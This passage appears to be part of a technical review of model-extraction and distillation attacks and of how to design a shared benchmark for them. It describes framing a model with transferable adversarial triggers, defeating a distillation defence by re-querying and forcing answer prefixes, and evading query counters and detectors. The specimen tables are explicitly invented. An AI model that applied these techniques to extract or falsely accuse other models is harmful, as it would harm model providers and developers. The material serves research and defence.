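If the match rate is above a threshold, the judge concludes that the suspect model is a copy. The reasoning is that an independent model would have no cause to give the same wrong labels. But adversarial examples made for one model often fool others, so a dishonest accuser can frame a model that doesn't exist yet:

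1. Train several models on data similar to what other developers will use.
2. Alter some images slightly so that all these models give the same wrong labels.
3. Register the images as triggers, with a timestamp.
4. Wait until someone releases a model for the same task, then accuse them.

The timestamp gives no protection, because the accuser really did register the triggers first.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes and tested the attack on six. One suspect was Amazon's Rekognition service, whose training data and architecture they didn't know. It matched about 68% of the triggers. Five of the schemes use a match rate, and their thresholds ranged from 2.9% to 55.5% when the judge set them midway between the rates for independent models and real copies. The false claim also succeeded against the sixth scheme, which uses a different statistic.

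The lowest threshold reflects the scheme more than the attack. In that case, independent models matched 3.7% of the triggers and real copies only 2.0%, so the scheme could not distinguish copies from independent models even with an honest accuser.

A judge can raise the threshold to the lowest match rate found among real copies. Liu and colleagues report that false claims still succeeded against every scheme but one after this change. Their figures show a second exception in a CIFAR-10 test, where the match rate was 69.3%, below the 76% threshold. The scheme that resisted best had a threshold of 100% on two datasets, so a real thief could evade it by changing the model's answer to a single trigger.

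The judge can provide better protection by training some independent models and running the triggers on them as well. If the triggers also flag those models, they are not evidence of copying. Alternatively, the judge can create the triggers. Developers can also defend themselves with adversarial training, which lowered the match rate on one CIFAR-10 model from 94.3% to 32.5%. It also reduced clean accuracy by about three points, and the 32.5% match rate was still above one scheme's midway threshold.

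In January 2025, *FIT-Print* (2025) reported that false claims still succeeded against three fingerprinting methods, and it proposed a more resistant one. For language models, MEA-Bench includes unrelated models in its lineage test but does not test for an accuser who chooses the evidence dishonestly.

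## What a shared evaluation suite for model extraction would need

Model extraction has no counterpart to RobustBench, where anyone can look up the best known result on a fixed model. Oliynyk and colleagues say a similar benchmark would be highly useful to the field. But an extraction benchmark can't simply copy RobustBench's design, because an extraction score depends on what the attacker started with.

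### Why a single ranking would mislead

Every attacker on a RobustBench leaderboard may use the same set of perturbations, but extraction attackers start with different data, pre-trained models and computing power, all of which affect the copy. Shafran and colleagues found that simply giving the attacker more of the target's training images made the copy much more accurate. In a single ranking, that improvement would look like the result of a better attack.

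Anyone can verify an adversarial example by running the model on it, regardless of how the attacker found it. Fidelity is also easy to check by comparing the substitute's answers with the target's. But nobody can tell from the finished substitute how many queries or what data went into it. The fidelity score means little without that information, because someone who owns the target's training data and labels can build a similar model without sending any queries.

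The lowest robust accuracy that any valid attack has reached is an upper bound on a model's robustness, whoever ran the attack. The corresponding figure for extraction would be the score of the best copy anyone has made. But if attackers had unlimited resources, the best copy might be a model that someone trained independently, which would score the same however well the provider protected the target.

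Separate tracks solve most of this problem, and RobustBench keeps separate leaderboards for different datasets and norms. If all attackers in a track have the same data, starting models and kind of answers from the target, the best result is a lower bound on what such an attacker can achieve. If the suite also gives stronger attackers everything that weaker ones have, results carry over from weaker attackers to stronger ones, but not the other way. For example, if someone reaches 80% fidelity with related images alone, an attacker who also has the original images can reach at least 80% by ignoring the originals.

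The drawback is that tracks divide a small field. A track needs at least two entries to produce a ranking, but a third of the 24 cells in Oliynyk and colleagues' grid contain at most one paper. Splitting each cell by whether the substitute is pre-trained and by three query budgets would make 144 tracks.

A suite could merge cells based on published results, though Oliynyk and colleagues don't propose this. Knowing the target's architecture made little difference to fidelity in *Attackers Can Do Better*, so the suite could record the architecture without giving it separate tracks. Few papers study targets that return explanations or gradients, so the suite could add those later. That leaves eight combinations of data and output. Every attacker could choose from the same list of pre-trained models, and each entry could include results at several query counts.

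Even eight tracks may be too many at first. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that attackers with more knowledge give a better estimate of a defence's worst case, and that attackers with related images may be the most realistic. A new suite could therefore start with two tracks, one for attackers who have original data and see probabilities, and one for attackers who have related data and see only labels.

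Libon and colleagues don't count any computation the attacker does on their own computers, because the provider can't limit it. But IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites Anthropic's observation that distillation at scale takes substantial computing power. It makes sense to leave computing power unlimited when testing a defence, since a real attacker may be willing to pay for it, but researchers comparing two attacks need to know how much each one used.

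Entries should also describe any training that follows distillation. Javaheri and colleagues argue that existing threat models stop at distillation, while capable attackers probably continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

### From recommendations to rules

Oliynyk and colleagues make recommendations for three stages of research:

- Before experiments, researchers should state the attacker's knowledge and query budget, choose targets of varying difficulty, and check whether the attacker's data overlaps with the target's.
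- During experiments, they should compare their attack with others that assume the same knowledge, report both accuracy and fidelity on an unmodified test set, and measure what each component of the attack contributes.
- Beyond the experiments, they should try the attack on real services and against defences, publish negative results and documented code, and disclose vulnerabilities responsibly.

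These recommendations depend on researchers following them voluntarily. Only a small fraction of the 47 papers explicitly defined a threat model, and some of those didn't test the one they defined. A shared suite could enforce many of the recommendations by rejecting incomplete entries.

Kurmanji, Au and colleagues argued in a June 2026 position paper that benchmarks should evaluate attacks and defences together under the constraints of a real API, the interface customers use to query a model. According to *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, they propose separating four activities: actively acquiring answers, distilling from fixed data, detecting attacks and intervening against them. They did not build the benchmark.

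Testing query selection and training method separately would help explain why an attack works. If every attacker trains on the same stored answers, differences in the results come from the training method. If attackers choose their own queries but use the same training method, differences come from the queries.

The table lists the parts a suite would need and distinguishes published proposals from inferences based on the failures of earlier tests.

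| Part | Failure it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen targets with known training data | Researchers attack different models and compare the scores | Oliynyk and colleagues recommend using the same target; publishing its training data is an inference |
| A server that counts queries | Attackers leave out queries used for validation | Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting them; the server is an inference |
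| Declared knowledge tracks | Better data or a better starting model passes for a better attack | Oliynyk and colleagues propose the categories |
| Query pools checked for overlap | The attacker trains on test material or has more relevant data than declared | Oliynyk and colleagues |
| Score of the substitute before extraction | The attack gets credit for skills the substitute already had | Libon and colleagues use this baseline; requiring it is an inference |
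| Fixed measures, with one attack for transferability | Larger perturbations make a copy look better | Oliynyk and colleagues call for a standard; the choice of attack is an inference |
| Realistic ordinary traffic | A detector's false alarms go unnoticed | Inference |
| Adaptive attackers | A defence stops only attackers who ignore it | Oliynyk and colleagues and Libon and colleagues |
| Verified reference code | A badly implemented attack makes a defence look strong | Oliynyk and colleagues ask for public code; verification is an inference |

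### Counting queries and fixing the interface

The server could count queries much as AttackBench's wrapper counts passes through a model. It should also record the number of distinct prompts.

The interface rules also matter. Libon and colleagues define a threat model by its query budget, number of distinct prompts and interface profile, which covers what the attacker can send, how the provider processes the answers and what the attacker receives. They showed how these factors affect ADS, the defence that alters a model's word choices to spoil distillation. Its inventors had assumed an attacker who sends each of 5,231 maths problems once.

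Libon and colleagues' attacker deleted repeated passages and asked again after wrong answers. With twice as many queries as problems, it recovered almost all of the substitute's lost accuracy at the three mildest of five defence settings. When they then let the attacker force every answer to begin with "First", the substitute's accuracy rose by about another five points, and with larger query budgets the defence had almost no effect at any setting.

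A suite has to fix both the interface and the query budget. Libon and colleagues suggest allowing the attacker as many queries as a legitimate user would need to get correct answers. If a defence makes half the answers wrong and each attempt is independent, a user needs two attempts per question on average, so an attacker with 5,000 questions should get at least 10,000 queries.

### Checking the data and the starting model

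The suite can compare files to find exact duplicates between the attacker's data and the target's training data. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that preprocessing may slightly change shared data, so the suite should also check for near-duplicates. Both checks require targets with published training data, which rules out many open-weight language models.

An attacker can still have an advantage when the test questions are kept out of the query pool. MEA-Bench separates the two, but five of its six accuracy tests come from datasets that also supplied queries, so the attacker can practise on the same kinds of questions. A suite could allow this but should declare it as part of the attacker's knowledge.

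The score before extraction shows how much the substitute improved, but not whether the target caused the improvement. A second control would train the same starting model on the same questions with answers from a public source. The target's contribution is then:

gain from the target = substitute's score − score of the control trained without the target

The choice of public answers affects the result, so the suite should fix it in advance. Such controls would also be useful for policy. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that governments should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models, and a substitute's final score alone can't answer that question.

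### A common test of transferability

To make transferability scores comparable, Oliynyk and colleagues advise borrowing strong attacks and benchmarks from robustness research.

Auto-PGD would be a reasonable choice for the transfer test, with a fixed loss, number of steps and perturbation budget, which on CIFAR-10 could be the customary 8/255 under ℓ∞. Running all of AutoAttack would be less suitable, because it stops attacking an image once it fools the substitute. An example that only just fools the substitute may not fool the target, so the test should let Auto-PGD finish all its steps.

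The suite should also run the test on a model trained without the target's answers. Adversarial examples often transfer between independently trained models, so a transfer rate of 60% is poor evidence of copying if the independent model reaches 58%.

### Testing defences with ordinary traffic and adaptive attackers

A single extraction query may look harmless, so *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats detection as monitoring a stream of requests, where weak signals accumulate over time. To test this kind of detection, a shared suite would need long request streams from many accounts.

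Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three AI companies that made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, so a test that sends every query from one account would miss an important feature of these campaigns.

The ordinary traffic should include customer requests that resemble an attack. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes adversarial distillation from authorised distillation, which developers use to transfer skills cheaply from a large model to a small one. Researchers running benchmarks also send thousands of prepared questions.

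Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of ordinary traffic. If a detector raises no alarms on n independent batches, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 batches, while MEA-Bench had four. For defences that alter answers, the suite should also report the harm to ordinary users, as Jiang did in DistillGuard.

The suite should test every defence against at least one attacker who knows how it works. It could list the best result from any valid attack beside the result from the standard attacks, as RobustBench does in its "best known" column. Libon and colleagues recommend reporting results for several query budgets and interface profiles, and retesting whenever the API changes.

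### Verifying the reference code

Published code is useful only if others can tell which version produced a result. For each experiment, MEA-Bench records the command, settings, software versions, inputs and checksums of the output files. A checksum is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if someone edits the file. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) releases similar strings for its data and frozen code, and a record of predictions fixed in advance.

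These records show that a file is unchanged, but not that the attack inside it works. The suite's maintainers should therefore run each reference attack on a target with a known result and investigate any large difference from that result. They should repeat the run with several random seeds, since a single result can be unusually good or bad by chance.

### Public, hidden and commercial targets

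Public targets make experiments easy to repeat, but they also let researchers design attacks that work mainly on familiar models. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 45 used CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. One attack that sends noise as queries worked on MNIST classifiers but not on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

A public target also makes the query counter easy to evade. An attacker can download the model, query it a million times on their own machine, and then submit a substitute that supposedly needed only 10,000 queries. The count is reliable only if the weights are secret or the host runs the attack.

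Hidden targets create a different problem, because people can still query them through the test server. A team with five accounts and a limit of 10,000 queries on each could collect 50,000 answers. The host could prevent this by running submitted code in isolation and returning only the scores.

Combining public and hidden targets would keep most of the advantages of both. Researchers would develop attacks on public models, and the host would score them on hidden models of the same kind. The host would publish a checksum of each hidden model before testing began and release the weights when it retired the model. Others could then confirm that the target had not changed and repeat the experiments. Oliynyk and colleagues don't propose this arrangement, but it would meet their requirement that targets stay the same.

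Commercial services give the most realistic conditions, including real prices and limits on use. Oliynyk and colleagues highly recommend testing on them, but acknowledge that the provider may change the model, the researcher may be unable to measure accuracy on the original task, and the attack may damage the provider's intellectual property.

A service may even use two models to answer the queries in one experiment. According to *RAPID* (2026), Anthropic has reported that Claude Fable 5 uses a detector for requests related to distillation and falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 when it flags one. A substitute trained on answers from both models could copy both, which would make its fidelity to either hard to interpret. Interfaces also change. Libon and colleagues note that earlier Claude models let users write the beginning of an answer, but that Anthropic removed this feature starting with Opus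 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Tests on commercial models are better as a dated supplement than as part of a permanent ranking. A provider could make these tests more reproducible by giving the suite's host a fixed copy of a model and written permission to extract it.

### Legal limits and the release of attack code

Permission matters because extracting a commercial model may break the provider's terms of service. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate training method, but says the campaigns it detected violated its terms. MEA-Bench avoids the issue by attacking only open-weight models, and its ethics statement says the benchmark doesn't authorise anyone to extract a model.

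New laws could add to the uncertainty. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a US bill described by the think tank CNAS (2026), would direct the government to identify, punish and deter adversarial distillation. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April 2026. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, warns that measures against distillation could inadvertently criminalise standard academic benchmarking. A suite would reduce this risk if its maintainers owned the target models or had the owners' permission.

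Oliynyk and colleagues want researchers to publish documented attack code so that others can reproduce the results, but acknowledge that it may help malicious users. The danger depends on the code. Training a substitute on stored answers is ordinary fine-tuning, so withholding that code would protect little. Code for evading a particular company's detector is more sensitive, and the host could keep it private until the company has had time to respond.

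The host could still test private code and publish the scores, although outsiders couldn't fully check them. A simulation like Schwarzer and colleagues' is a safer way to study detection in public, because nobody has to test an attack on a live service.

### Who would host the suite, and what it would cost

Hosting the suite would take more work than hosting RobustBench, because evaluating an extraction attack requires training new substitute models. Testing one attack on four targets in two tracks, with three query budgets and three repetitions, would take 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 training runs. This is manageable for small image classifiers but expensive for language models. The host could limit costs by letting researchers do most of the work themselves on public targets and accepting only a few submissions a year for the hidden ones.

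Existing projects suggest several possible hosts for the suite. Academics run RobustBench, but its activity had slowed by 2025. An industry consortium such as MLCommons might have more money and better access to commercial models, but its members could have an interest in making their own defences look good. A government could also fund the suite, as DARPA did with Armory. It would be reasonable for companies or governments to pay while independent researchers choose the targets and publish the results.

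Each result should also include the attacker's cost, because the number of queries can be misleading. Suppose a service charges $10 for a million tokens of output. An attack that makes 10,000 queries with answers of 100 tokens costs $10. Another attack makes only 2,000 queries, but its answers are 5,000 tokens each, so it costs $100.

Oliynyk and colleagues note that query charges leave out the cost of training the substitute and finding good settings for it. A fuller estimate is:

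attack cost = query charges + cost of data + cost of all training runs, including failed ones

Prices change, so the suite should record tokens and compute hours and calculate the cost from a dated price list. Libon and colleagues suggest judging an attacker's budget against the next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model from scratch. An attack that costs more than the alternative may still work, but few people would have reason to use it.

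### A specimen entry

The following entry is for a language model, and all its numbers are invented. The test is multiple choice, so fidelity is the share of questions on which a model chooses the same answer as the target.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Frozen model T1, 80% accuracy |
| Track | Public questions, text-only answers, starting model from an approved list |
| Defence | None |
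| Queries | 9,000 for training and 1,000 for validation |
| Distinct questions | 5,000 |
| Starting model | 60% accuracy, 62% fidelity |
| Control trained on public answers | 64% accuracy, 66% fidelity |
| Substitute | 68% accuracy, 75% fidelity |
| Range over three runs | 67% to 69% accuracy |
| Query charges | $50 for 5 million tokens |
| Computing cost | $60 for 20 hours |

The substitute is eight percentage points more accurate than the starting model, but the control gained four points without the target's answers. Those answers therefore added about four points of accuracy and nine of fidelity, for $110.

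The next table compares this entry with five other invented results. Anything not mentioned is the same as in the specimen.

| Other result | Permitted conclusion | Forbidden conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Another attack reaches 72% accuracy | It produced a more accurate copy under these conditions | It would also do better on other targets |
| Another attack reaches 70% with 5,000 queries | It was more accurate with fewer queries | It is cheaper, unless its full cost is known |
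| An attacker with the target's training data reaches 76% | An attacker with that data can reach at least 76% | The attack method is better |
| The same attack reaches 72% on target T2 | The copy of T2 scored higher on this test | T2 is easier to copy |
| The same attack reaches 62% against a defence | The defence lowered this attack's result by six points | The defence would stop an attacker who adapts to it |

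The comparison between T1 and T2 is misleading if the two targets have different accuracies. If T2 is 95% accurate, the substitute's 72% closes 12 of the 35 percentage points between the starting model and the target, or 34%. On T1, the substitute closes 8 of 20 points, or 40%. By that measure the attack did better on T1, although its copy of T2 was more accurate.

In the last row, the substitute is less accurate than the control trained on public answers. An attacker who noticed this would discard the target's answers and use the control, which scores 64%. The defence therefore removes the benefit of this attack, but the six-point drop overstates its practical effect because the attacker's best available model is only four points worse than before.
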